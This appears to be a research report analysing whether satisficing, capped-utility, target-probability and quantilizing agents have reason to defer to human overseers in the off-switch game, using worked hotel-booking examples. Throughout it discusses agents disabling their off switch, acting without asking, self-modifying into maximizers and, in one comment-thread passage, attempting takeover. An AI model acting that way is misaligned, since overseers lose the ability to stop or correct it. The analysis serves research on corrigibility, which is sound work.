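# Do satisficing and quantilizing agents have reason to defer to human overseers?

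## The argument for deference and the agents it was not written for

An artificial agent *defers* to a human overseer when it proposes an action, waits for the answer and abides by it. AI safety researchers have long asked whether an agent could have its own reason to defer, since an agent usually achieves less of its goal if it is switched off. The best-known formal answer comes from decision theory. Suppose the agent is trying to get a person what that person wants, but is unsure what that is. The person's yes or no then gives the agent information about what they want. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability) can expect to choose better with that information than without it.

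But a maximizing agent tasked with making money on the stock market might crash the market along the way, because its utility function doesn't account for crashes. *New paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcing a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives this example. Such worries have led people to look for *mild optimization*, the general name for designs that pursue a goal without maximizing it. A *satisficer* settles for an option that is good enough. Taylor's design, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from the better part of a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take.

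There is an argument that a maximizer should defer to human overseers, but satisficing and quantilizing agents are designed not to maximize. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of these agents in the model behind that argument. The place to start is the model itself, particularly the step that relies on the agent maximizing.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, stripped the problem down to one robot, one human and one candidate action. The action would be worth some amount U to the human. The robot moves first, and it can do any of the following:

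- act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the off switch, say), which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. If she lets it go ahead, it performs the action and the result is U. If she presses the switch, the result is 0.

The robot's payoff simply is the human's payoff. What it lacks is knowledge of U. She can't write her utility function down for it, so it has only a probability distribution over the values U might take. (Its ignorance needn't concern her tastes. A robot that knew her utility function perfectly might still lack some fact about the world that she has, and propose something she knows to be disastrous.)

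The quantity to watch is the *deference margin*, Δ: the expected utility of deferring minus the expected utility of the better of the other two moves. Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. Then

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human, in this model, permits the action exactly when U is at least zero. Put her in the game and compare the moves. Where the action is good, deferring and acting at once come to the same thing. Where it is bad, the robot that acted takes the loss and the robot that deferred gets zero, so deferring beats acting by the expected size of the losses it averts. Switching off averts the same losses but throws away the gains as well, so deferring beats switching off by the expected size of the gains. Δ is whichever of these two advantages is smaller:

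Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0) }.

Neither term can be negative. That is the first half of Theorem 1: against a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. The second half is that deferring is strictly best whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. (The paper prints a strict inequality for the first half too, which looks like a slip, since its proof establishes only that Δ is non-negative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, restates the claim as Δ ≥ 0.)

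The result depends on a correlation between the human's answer and the value of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing the human with a chance event, such as a lightning strike, that stops the robot with a fixed probability whatever the action is worth. Deferring then yields a weighted average of E[U] and zero, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Uncertainty also gives an agent no reason to defer if it can learn nothing more about its reward function, because it can replace the distribution with its average and behave exactly as before.

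The margin grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value of the action moves away from zero in either direction. For a bell-shaped belief centred on zero, it is about 0.4 standard deviations (own calculation). The margin vanishes if the robot is certain that the action is good, because it is then also certain that the human will say yes, and deferring and acting have the same expected utility. Even a maximizer then needs a *tie-breaking rule*, a further fact about the agent that decides between options it finds equally acceptable.

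### Alice's hotel

Neth works through a numerical example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice, the person it works for, but it doesn't know how she would feel about that. Its belief about the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60.

Booking outright is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60% chance that Alice accepts, in which case its value is between 0 and 60 and averages 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The other formula also gives 8 (own calculation). It multiplies Rob's 40% probability that Alice would reject the booking by the average loss of 20 that her refusal would prevent.

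Now make Rob confident. Its belief runs from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she'd want the hotel.

| Rob's belief about the booking | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Deferring still scores highest, by half a unit on a scale a hundred units wide. A maximizer defers whether the margin is 0.5 or 8, because its choice depends only on which option scores highest. Most of the problems with milder agents arise because their choices don't work this way.

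Suppose instead that Alice approves 60% of proposals by tossing a weighted coin. In the first version of the example, deferring would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob should book without asking (own calculation). The example itself assumes that Alice never makes a mistake and that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, and both idealizations matter to the result.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about the *value of information*, which is how much an agent expects to gain by learning something before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved this theorem in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*.

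Good's agent can choose from a set of acts now, or it can first make an observation, at no loss of utility, and then choose. By the theorem, the expected utility of observing first is at least as high as that of choosing now, and strictly higher unless the same act would be best whatever the agent observed.

To prove this, let f(j,k) be the probability of result k of the observation times the expected utility of act j given that result. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, so the highest expected utility it can get is max_j Σ_k f(j,k). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, which gives it Σ_k max_j f(j,k). The second value can't be smaller than the first, because an agent that looks first can still pick the same act for every result.

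In the first hotel problem, the results are Alice's "yes" and "no". Booking contributes 18 under "yes" and −8 under "no", and doing nothing contributes zero under both. An agent that must choose the same act under both results can get a total of at most 18 − 8 = 10, but one that can choose separately for each result can get 18 + 0 = 18 by booking only after a "yes".

Several assumptions hold this up. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, drew out the ones that Good's presentation leaves implicit, with some memorable counterexamples.

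- The observation must be free in a strong sense. It mustn't change the agent's options, its utilities or the state of the world it is about. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it. Neth raises a version closer to the hotel: Rob's proposal might alter what Alice wants.
- The agent calculates expected utility in Savage's way, keeping acts apart from the states of the world. In some rival decision theories, where an act can count as evidence about the state, the theorem fails.
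- The agent updates its beliefs by conditionalization (its new probability for a claim is its old probability for that claim given what it has observed), and it is certain beforehand that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he sees.
- After learning, the agent will choose the act with the highest expected utility, and again it knows this beforehand.

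The last of these matters most here. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. In the hotel problem, he does nothing when Alice says yes and books when she says no. His expected value is −8, whereas booking without asking her would have given him 10. An agent that asks but books whatever she says still gets 10. The same free information is therefore worth 8 to a maximizer, nothing to an agent that ignores it and −18 to the loser (own calculation). The value of information to an agent depends on how the agent will use it. A satisficer doesn't seek out the worst act, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will take the best one after learning. Neth, who also doubts on broader grounds how widely the theorem applies, notes that it fails even for agents that are unsure whether they'll maximize.

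The case for deference doesn't necessarily fail with this assumption, because in the off-switch game Alice makes the later choice and Rob abides by it. The figure of 18 requires Alice to choose well and Rob to keep to the arrangement, but Rob doesn't need to be good at choosing once the answer is known.

But Rob makes an earlier choice, which is whether to defer. Theorem 1 shows that deferring has the highest expected utility. Concluding that Rob defers requires another premise, that Rob does whatever has the highest expected utility. This premise is easy to overlook because it is true of a maximizer by definition.

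### Three agents that share a name

The idea of settling for a good enough option goes back to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with a chooser of limited knowledge and computing power. Simon's chooser examines its alternatives one at a time and takes the first it finds satisfactory. In his running example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer of at least that much.

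The order in which a satisficer examines its options therefore matters a great deal. In the house example, the market determines that order. A chess player, by contrast, may find a move that forces mate and play it without checking whether another move does the same. Simon admitted that for such cases "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined", so we cannot predict which of several good moves the player will make. The threshold for a satisfactory option can also rise when such options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

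Under Simon's test, an uncertain option passes only if every outcome that might follow from it is satisfactory. (Rob's booking would fail this test at any bar above −40.) Simon concluded that once the search has turned up an option that passes, the chooser "is certain that he cannot better his choice by securing additional information". That is correct given his premises, because his simplest payoff scale has only the values "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", so no option can be better than one that is guaranteed to be satisfactory.

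Writers on AI have since used "satisficer" for at least three different agents, and each has some root in Simon's paper.

The **threshold satisficer** accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level τ, which is how MIRI's post defines satisficing. The definition leaves the choice among acceptable options to a tie-breaking rule, and Simon's "first one found" is one such rule among many. A threshold satisficer could also choose at random, always take the option that is easiest to carry out, or always take the one that leaves it with the most resources.

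The **capped-utility agent** picks the option with the highest E[min(U, c)], where c is the cap on the utility it maximizes. Simon came near this idea when he answered the objection that a seller who calls both $16,000 and $25,000 "very satisfactory" would still prefer $25,000. One of his replies was that if extra money brings sharply diminishing returns, rating both prices as "satisfactory" may be a decent approximation of what the seller cares about.

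The **target-probability agent** picks the option with the highest probability of reaching a set level t, Pr(U ≥ t). This is equivalent to maximizing the expectation of Simon's two-valued payoff, scored 1 if U ≥ t and 0 otherwise, because the expectation of such a payoff is the probability that it is 1. Simon's own chooser instead looked for an option guaranteed to reach the level.

These three are easy to confuse because each has a threshold above which it is satisfied, but they can disagree about even a simple choice. In an invented example, Rob is comparing two hotels, and τ, c and t are all 10. The grand hotel is worth 30 to Alice with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1 (perhaps it brings back a bad memory). The plain one is worth 15 with probability 0.8 and 5 otherwise.

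| | Grand hotel | Plain hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 22 | 13 |
| Expected utility with a cap at 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Probability of reaching 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The threshold satisficer accepts either hotel, since 22 and 13 both meet its threshold. The capped-utility agent books the plain one because the cap removes the grand hotel's upside but leaves its full downside. The target-probability agent books the grand one, and would do so even if the −50 were −5,000, because it ignores how far an outcome falls short of the target.

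The capped-utility and target-probability agents are still maximizers. They maximize the expectation of a reshaped utility function, so much of the machinery around Good's theorem still applies to them, with the reshaped function in place of the original. The threshold satisficer instead divides its options into those that meet the threshold and those that don't, and has no further preference among those that do.

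An ordinary maximizer can look like a satisficer. In an appendix, Simon showed that a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can maximize his expected sale price by setting each day's acceptance price equal to what he can expect to get by holding out. Like the man who is satisfied with $15,000, this seller takes the first offer above his acceptance price, so an onlooker would have trouble telling them apart. The difference is that the maximizer calculates his acceptance price from the offers he expects, rather than from what would satisfy him.

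### The quantilizer

Taylor's design does specify how the agent chooses among its top-ranked actions. It needs a *base distribution* γ over actions, often a model of how likely a human would be to take each one, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of γ's probability, and samples from them in proportion to γ. If γ models human behavior, a 0.1-quantilizer draws at random from the best tenth of what people ordinarily do.

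Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the definition in full. Order the actions from worst to best by expected utility. Going down from the top, find the action at which the accumulated base probability first reaches q, and call it the threshold action. Then the quantilizer takes

- each action above the threshold with probability γ(a)/q;
- the threshold action with whatever probability is left over;
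- each action below the threshold with probability zero.

Suppose people in Rob's position choose among four hotels, which Rob can rank by expected utility. The base probabilities below are again made up.

| Hotel, best first | Base distribution (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
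| Fourth | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 1 the agent imitates people, taking each action as often as they do, and its ranking of the options has no effect. As q falls towards zero, it turns into a maximizer that can only pick actions to which the base distribution γ gives some probability. In between, it never takes any action with more than 1/q times that action's probability under γ.

MIRI's post presents quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. But a quantilizer's standard is relative, while a threshold satisficer's is a fixed τ. If everything people ordinarily do in some situation is terrible, the satisficer finds nothing acceptable, but the quantilizer still samples from the less terrible part. If everything is excellent, the satisficer accepts any of it, and the quantilizer still discards the lower portion.

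Options with equal expected utility also need a convention. Carey allows any ordering among them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead splits the probability at the threshold among tied options in proportion to their base probabilities. This choice would normally matter little, but deferring and acting tie exactly when the agent is sure that the overseer would say yes, and the convention can then determine how often the agent defers.

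### What there is to find out

The question "Does this agent have reason to defer?" combines several things that occur together in a maximizer but can occur separately in satisficers and quantilizers.

One question is whether the agent *ranks* deferring above both acting at once and switching off. The threshold satisficer and the quantilizer score their options by expected utility, while the other two agents use capped expected utility or the probability of success. Theorem 1 already answers the question for the agents that score by plain expected utility, and Rob's comparison is 18 against 10 whichever of these agents he is. For the agents with a reshaped utility function, the scores must be recalculated on the assumption that Alice still answers by her own utility, not Rob's version of it.

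Another question is whether the ranking changes what the agent does. We can test this by holding everything else fixed, shrinking the deference margin to zero, and seeing whether the agent becomes any less likely to defer. A maximizer that doesn't value asking for its own sake might well stop deferring. If an agent would be just as likely to defer as before, the margin was never its reason for deferring.

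If the ranking does not make the agent defer, something else still may, such as a tie-breaking rule that favours asking, or a base distribution drawn from people who check with one another before spending someone else's money. Such an agent might defer quite reliably, but it would do so because someone chose that rule or distribution, not because of Theorem 1.

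## The view that the incentive survives

A capped-utility agent and a quantilizer both still maximize expected value in a sense, but within limits that make them mild. The first is limited in how much an outcome can count, and the second in how much probability an action can receive. The argument for deference requires an agent that prefers higher expected value and an overseer whose answer provides it, so there is a decent case that it applies to these agents too.

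Nobody seems to have defended this whole position in print. Its parts come from mathematical work on the value of information, papers on quantilizers that don't discuss off switches, and a comment thread. Together they make a stronger case than one might expect. In one respect, a quantilizer has more to gain from deferring than a maximizer does.

### A cap on utility

Suppose Rob maximizes the expectation of min(U, c), where the cap c is above zero. Alice pays no attention to the cap. She still says yes exactly when the booking is worth at least zero to her. (Figures for Rob without a named source are own calculations.)

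The cap never turns a good outcome into a bad one or the reverse. With a cap of 10, a booking worth 50 to Alice counts as 10 for Rob, which is still better than nothing, and a booking worth −30 counts as −30. So when Alice says yes, Rob does at least as well on its capped scale by booking as by doing nothing, and when she says no, it does better by doing nothing. Deferring therefore gives Rob the better of the two results for every possible value of U, and neither acting at once nor switching off can beat that.

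To find the margin, write E[X; A] for the expectation of X when X counts as zero wherever A is false. Deferring is worth E[min(U, c); U > 0]. Acting at once is worth the same amount minus the losses, E[−U; U < 0], and switching off is worth zero. So

Δ = min{ E[−U; U < 0], E[min(U, c); U > 0] }.

This is the formula from Theorem 1 with the gains capped and the losses unchanged. In the first hotel problem, where Rob's belief is uniform from −40 to 60, the losses are still 8. With a cap of 10, there is a 10% chance that the booking is worth between 0 and 10, averaging 5, and a 50% chance that it reaches the cap. The gains are therefore 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and Δ is also 5.5.

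| Cap | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | −2.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | −5.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A cap of 20 nearly halves the value of deferring but leaves the margin at 8, because Rob's next-best move is still to book at once, and the cap lowers the value of that move by the same amount. Once the cap falls below about 15.3, Rob would rather switch off than book without asking, and the margin then equals the capped value of deferring. The margin approaches zero only as the cap does. At a cap of zero, Rob is already fully satisfied when switched off, so it has no use for the booking.

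The cap can also make the margin matter more. In the version where Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, Δ is 0.5 both without a cap and with a cap of 10. But deferring is worth 40.5 to the uncapped Rob and only 8.5 to the capped one, so the margin is about 1% of the total without the cap and 6% with it. People have noticed a capped agent's interest in checking before, but as a fault. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong mentions that a paperclip-making agent with a bounded utility function might "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has. Such an agent has almost certainly reached its bound, and all it can still gain is a little more certainty. This trait is a problem if we want the agent to stop working, but it is useful if we want the agent to check with someone before it spends her money.

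None of this depends on the shape of Rob's belief, since Theorem 1 applies to any distribution, including that of min(U, c). But when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went on to allow for human mistakes, they assumed a bell-shaped belief. A capped payoff can't have that shape, because the cap concentrates probability on a single value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) characterizes the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. Its analysis can therefore be applied to a capped agent with an unreliable overseer.

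The argument works however the designer reshapes the utility function, as long as good outcomes stay above zero and bad ones below. Simon's two-valued payoff doesn't meet this condition. It counts both a bad booking and no booking as "unsatisfactory", so an agent that maximizes it gains nothing from Alice's refusal.

### A quantilizer maximizes under a limit

A quantilizer can be treated as a maximizer even though it picks its action at random. Suppose that Rob chooses the probability distribution from which it will draw the action. It may choose any distribution in which no action a has a probability above γ(a)/q.

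To get the highest expected utility, Rob should give the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then do the same for the second best, and so on until no probability is left. This is optimal because moving probability from a worse action to a better one that is still below its limit raises expected utility.

This procedure is quantilization. For the four hotels in the earlier example, it gives exactly the probabilities in the table.

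The limit guards against harms that the agent's utility function leaves out. As MIRI summarizes Taylor's result, the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on γ, and no other strategy with that guarantee gets more expected utility. The guarantee holds because the agent takes no action more than ten times as often as people ordinarily do, so it can't cause more than ten times the ordinary expected harm, whatever the harms turn out to be, as long as they are never negative.

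Once we describe the quantilizer in this way, we can ask whether free information helps it. Let b be Rob's current belief about the state of the world, and let V(b) be the highest expected utility that Rob can get with that belief while respecting the limit:

V(b) = max Σ_a P(a)·E_b[U(a)], over all distributions P with P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a.

For a fixed permitted distribution P, expected utility is an average over states weighted by the belief b, so its graph against b is a straight line (or a plane, if there are more than two states). V is the upper edge of all these lines. Such an edge can bend upwards but never downwards, so V is *convex*.

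Before Rob learns something, it can list the beliefs it might end up with. Their average, weighted by how likely each one is, equals its present belief. And for a convex function, the average of the values at several points is never below the value at the average point. So

E[V(belief after learning)] ≥ V(belief now),

and free information can't lower what a quantilizer expects to achieve.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves both steps for an ordinary decision problem, in which the agent can choose freely from a set of actions. To apply the proof here, we have to treat each permitted distribution as an action, which is legitimate. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, identify an action with a list of payoffs, one for each state of the world, and analyse the value of information using only the set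 of available lists. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) likewise replaces the whole decision problem with a closed convex set of such lists, which leaves maximal expected utility unchanged. Because any mixture of two permitted distributions is itself permitted, the quantilizer's distributions also yield a closed convex set of lists, though a smaller one than a maximizer's.

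The set must also stay the same when Rob learns something, which requires γ to stay fixed. If γ is a model of human behavior, it might well change, since hardly anyone who has just heard Alice refuse a hotel goes on to book it. That change would help Rob, but other changes could hurt. If good news tends to make people careless, an agent that models them closely could do worse with the news than without it.

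### Learning the answer and handing over the choice

The convexity argument shows that information doesn't hurt a quantilizer, but it doesn't show that information helps much. Suppose that Rob chooses between booking and not booking, that people in its position do each half the time, and that Rob can find out, without giving anything up, whether the booking would be good or bad for Alice. It then quantilizes over the two options.

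At q = 0.8, Rob can't choose either option with a probability above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Without the information, booking has the higher expected value (10 against 0), so Rob books with probability 0.625 and expects 6.25. With the information, it chooses the right option with probability 0.625 and the wrong one with probability 0.375. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good, with an average value of 30, in which case Rob expects 0.625 × 30 = 18.75. If the booking is bad, with an average value of −20, Rob expects −0.375 × 20 = −7.5. Its overall expectation is 0.6 × 18.75 − 0.4 × 7.5 = 8.25, so the information is worth 8.25 − 6.25 = 2.

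If Rob hands the choice to Alice, her decision stands. The booking then goes ahead exactly when it is good, which is worth 18. The value of q makes no difference, because Rob no longer draws an action at random once Alice has answered.

| q | Choose without information | Learn, then choose | Let Alice's decision stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 8.25 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 18 |

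At q = 0.5, either option can take all the probability, so Rob behaves as a maximizer and gains 8 in both ways. As q rises, the gain from learning falls from 8 to 2 and then to 0, because at q = 1 the only permitted distribution is γ itself, and Rob books half the time whatever it knows. Meanwhile the gain from handing over the choice rises from 8 to 11.75 and then to 13. (These gains compare deferring with what the quantilizer would otherwise do. The deference margin compares it with the better of booking for certain and switching off, so Δ is 8 in every row.)

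The milder the agent is, the less it gains from knowing the right answer and the more it gains from letting someone else act on it. Even when the quantilizer knows the right answer, its limit makes it choose wrongly three times in eight. Alice has no such limit, so the quantilizer has good reason to leave the choice to her.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning, but for a different reason. When Rob defers, it gives up the option of hearing Alice refuse and booking anyway. A maximizer can prefer to keep that option if the overseer's answers are sometimes misleading. In Neth's example, the confident Rob faces a 2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants. Deferring is then worth slightly less than 40, whereas learning her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. In the original game, where Alice's answers are reliable, Neth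 finds that the distinction makes no difference. But a quantilizer does better in that game by giving up the option. At q = 0.8, giving it up is worth 18 and keeping it is worth 8.25.

This bears on a worry that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise in their conclusion. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from them what she wants, and then decide for itself. For a maximizer with an equally good source elsewhere, disabling the switch is worth as much as deferring, so a small disadvantage to asking Alice could make deferring the worse option. For the quantilizer with q = 0.8, disabling the switch is worth less than half as much as deferring. This is probably the strongest point in favour of the view, because it gives a mild agent a reason to defer that a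 maximizer doesn't have.

The figure of 18 assumes that Alice knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the human doesn't. A person wants an AI assistant to help her delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. If it always asks before running the code, her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, whichever version the code works on. It can then be optimal for the assistant not to defer in some cases, even though she is perfectly rational. If the assistant learned which version she has, it could combine that with what it knows about the code, but that knowledge goes unused when it leaves the decision to her.

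The quantilizer's reason for handing over its choices doesn't depend on Alice being human. A maximizing program that knew what Alice wanted would also be worth 18 to Rob. Armstrong's post describes this kind of danger in satisficers, since a satisficer that can modify itself can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. MIRI's answer for quantilizers is that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so has very low probability under γ, even if it would raise expected utility. But the quantilizer will also avoid asking Alice if that has very low probability under γ, so how often it defers depends on γ as well as on the score of 18.

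### Who holds the premises

The premise that a well-defined satisficer is a maximizer with a bounded utility function has had defenders at least since the comments on Armstrong's post. Armstrong himself meant a threshold satisficer, whose goal one commenter wrote as min(E[paperclips], 9). The commenter pointed out that, strangely, this agent would be satisfied with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. The commenter asked whether it wouldn't be more intuitive to put the cap inside the expectation, as E[min(paperclips, 9)]. An agent with that goal would turn down the gamble and make nine paperclips.

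Another commenter argued that being satisfied has to be part of what the agent wants. If it is only a rule added to a utility function that always favours more, the agent will treat the rule as an imposition and ignore it when possible. The commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants to maximize money and lives under the rule of law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he wants.

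Armstrong agreed that an agent with the cap inside its utility function is a maximizer, and thought the remaining dispute was only about words. But the difference matters for deference, because the result about the cap applies to the commenters' agent and not to his. Nobody in the thread asks whether either agent would let a human stop it. The closest anyone comes is to suggest that a satisficer might make modest requests instead of trying to take over the world, because a takeover would provoke opposition and might fail. This gives the satisficer no reason to hold back if it is sure that a takeover would succeed.

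For quantilizers, Taylor's optimality result supplies the premise about maximizing under a limit. The argument also needs the quantilizer to rank its actions by an uncertain estimate of the human's own payoff, as the robot in the off-switch game does, and this premise is harder to grant. The quantilizers that Carey studied rank actions by an *explicit reward*, which stands in for what the designer wants but leaves some of it out. In one of Carey's environments, a simulated hopping robot gets its explicit reward for leaning forward, while its true score depends on how long it keeps going and how far it travels. An agent trained to maximize the explicit reward leaned forward and fell over.

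A person watching the hopper would want to stop it before it fell, but stopping it would be a mistake according to the explicit reward. An agent that takes this reward as final has nothing to learn from her, and it loses reward whenever she stops a lean that would have earned reward. Quantilizing doesn't change that, because q limits how hard the agent pursues its reward but doesn't change the reward. So the argument in this section applies to a quantilizer that ranks actions by an uncertain estimate of what Alice wants, and a designer would have to build in that uncertainty separately.

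## The view that settling for enough removes the reason to wait

A threshold satisficer scores its options by expected utility, as a maximizer does, so in the off-switch game it also gives deferring the highest score. But it accepts any option that reaches its threshold τ. If acting at once reaches τ, the satisficer may act without asking Alice, even though asking would score higher. On this view, the argument for deference fails at its last step, which requires the robot to do whatever scores best.

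This is correct for most thresholds, and something similar is true of the target-probability agent. Philosophers and economists have also shown that agents that don't maximize expected utility may turn down free information, but this supports the view less than one might expect.

### The threshold window

In the first hotel problem, switching off is worth 0, booking at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18. (Figures for Rob without a named source are again this report's own calculations.) The moves Rob can accept depend on τ.

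| Threshold τ | Moves that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 or just below | switch off, book at once, defer |
| Above 0, up to 10 | book at once, defer |
| Above 10, up to 18 | defer |
| Above 18 | none |

Rob must defer only if τ is above 10 and no higher than 18. The lower limit is the value of the best move Rob can make without Alice, and the upper limit is the value of deferring. The width of this range is therefore Δ for any belief Rob might have, and here Δ is 8. If Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, the range runs from 40 to 40.5.

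Deferring is the best of the three moves, so if τ is inside the window, only the move a maximizer would choose can meet it. But a satisficer is meant to be able to settle for less than the best. If its designer sets τ low enough to allow that, booking without asking becomes acceptable too.

A fixed threshold also works badly when the stakes change. Suppose τ is 15, so that Rob has to defer in the first hotel problem, and then multiply every possible value of the booking by ten. Booking at once is now worth 100, deferring is worth 180, and Δ has grown from 8 to 80. Alice's veto matters ten times as much, but Rob no longer has to ask her, because 100 is above 15.

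When τ is below the window, whether Rob defers depends on how it breaks ties. If τ is 5 and Rob picks at random among acceptable moves, it defers half the time. If it takes the first acceptable move it finds, the outcome depends on search order. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), a paper on choice from ordered lists, describes this first-acceptable rule as a common way to model satisficing. Search order may well work against asking. Rob has to think of a booking before it can propose it, so "book the hotel" is likely to come up before "ask Alice about booking the hotel". With τ at 5, the search would then end before Rob considered asking.

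Simon allowed the threshold to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, and this could help. A rise from 5 to 12 would bring Rob into the window. A further rise to 20 would put Rob above the window, where no option is acceptable and the definition of a threshold satisficer doesn't determine what Rob does.

Writers have filled that gap in different ways. *Decisions over Sequences* discusses a version by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which the chooser takes the last option on its list, so Rob defers if deferring comes last. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer below its threshold could keep deciding as a maximizer would, in which case Rob defers.

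*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) considers agents that learn from rewards. In one of its models, the agent chooses at random when no action reaches the level it aspires to, which would give Rob a one-in-three chance of deferring. When at least one action reaches that level, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If Rob had accurate estimates for all three moves, it would defer at every threshold below 18. This agent satisfices about when to stop exploring, then picks the best option it knows of. It still has reason to defer below the window because it breaks ties by maximizing.

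### A veto that can't help to reach the target

The target-probability agent maximizes the probability of reaching a set level t, so it always has a definite ranking. Alice's veto still gives it no strict reason to defer. In the first hotel problem, its chances of success are as follows.

| Target t | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 55% | 0% | 55% |
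| 0 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| −10 | 70% | 100% | 100% |

If the target is above zero, Alice blocks only plans that would have missed it, and her refusal leaves Rob with zero, which also misses it. If the target is zero or less, deferring and switching off both always reach it. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either of the other moves, but never better than both, whatever Rob believes about the booking.

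The tie would remain if the losses were much larger. Suppose that every bad booking harmed Alice a thousand times as much. Compared with booking at once, asking her would then avert an expected loss of 8,000. An agent with a target of 5 would still see a 55% chance of success either way. (A capped-utility agent doesn't have this problem, because its cap leaves losses at their full size.)

Good's theorem applies to this agent's reshaped utility function, so the agent isn't averse to information as such. The information in Alice's refusal is useless to Rob only because the game has no other action for Rob to try. Suppose that after a refusal Rob could book a guesthouse instead, which has a 30% chance of being worth 10 to Alice, whatever she thinks of the hotel, and is otherwise worth nothing. With a target of 5, deferring now succeeds 55% + 0.4 × 30% = 67% of the time, while booking the hotel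 at once still succeeds 55% of the time. The tie between deferring and booking at once therefore depends on the game having only one candidate action. The threshold satisficer's indifference doesn't depend on this, because adding a better option never gives it a reason to reject one that is good enough.

### When knowing more makes the result worse

Free information can harm a threshold satisficer. Suppose the threshold τ is 5 and the world is in one of two equally likely states. The agent has two options. Option A is worth 10 in both states, and option B is worth 8 in one state and 0 in the other.

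Without further information, B has an expected utility of 4, so only A is acceptable and the agent gets 10. Suppose the agent instead learns the state before it chooses. In the state where B is worth 8, both options are acceptable, and an agent that picks at random gets 9 on average. In the other state it takes A and gets 10. Its overall average is 9.5, half a unit less than it gets without the information (own calculation). If it always picks B when both are acceptable, perhaps because B is less work, its overall average is 9.

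A maximizer would have taken A every time. The informed satisficer could do so too, but nothing in its design ensures that it will. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds a related problem in a different kind of agent, which judges its plans by their worst-case expected value. Free information can have negative value for that agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can follow a plan that ignores the information.

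There is a limit to how much harm this does by the satisficer's own standard. Suppose that, whatever the agent learns, at least one option will still reach τ. Then it will get an expected utility of at least τ after every possible result, and so the average over all results is also at least τ. Learning is therefore always acceptable to it. In the example, choosing now is worth 10 and learning first is worth 9.5, and an agent with a threshold of 5 is content with both. (It would also be content to pay up to 5 units to stay ignorant.)

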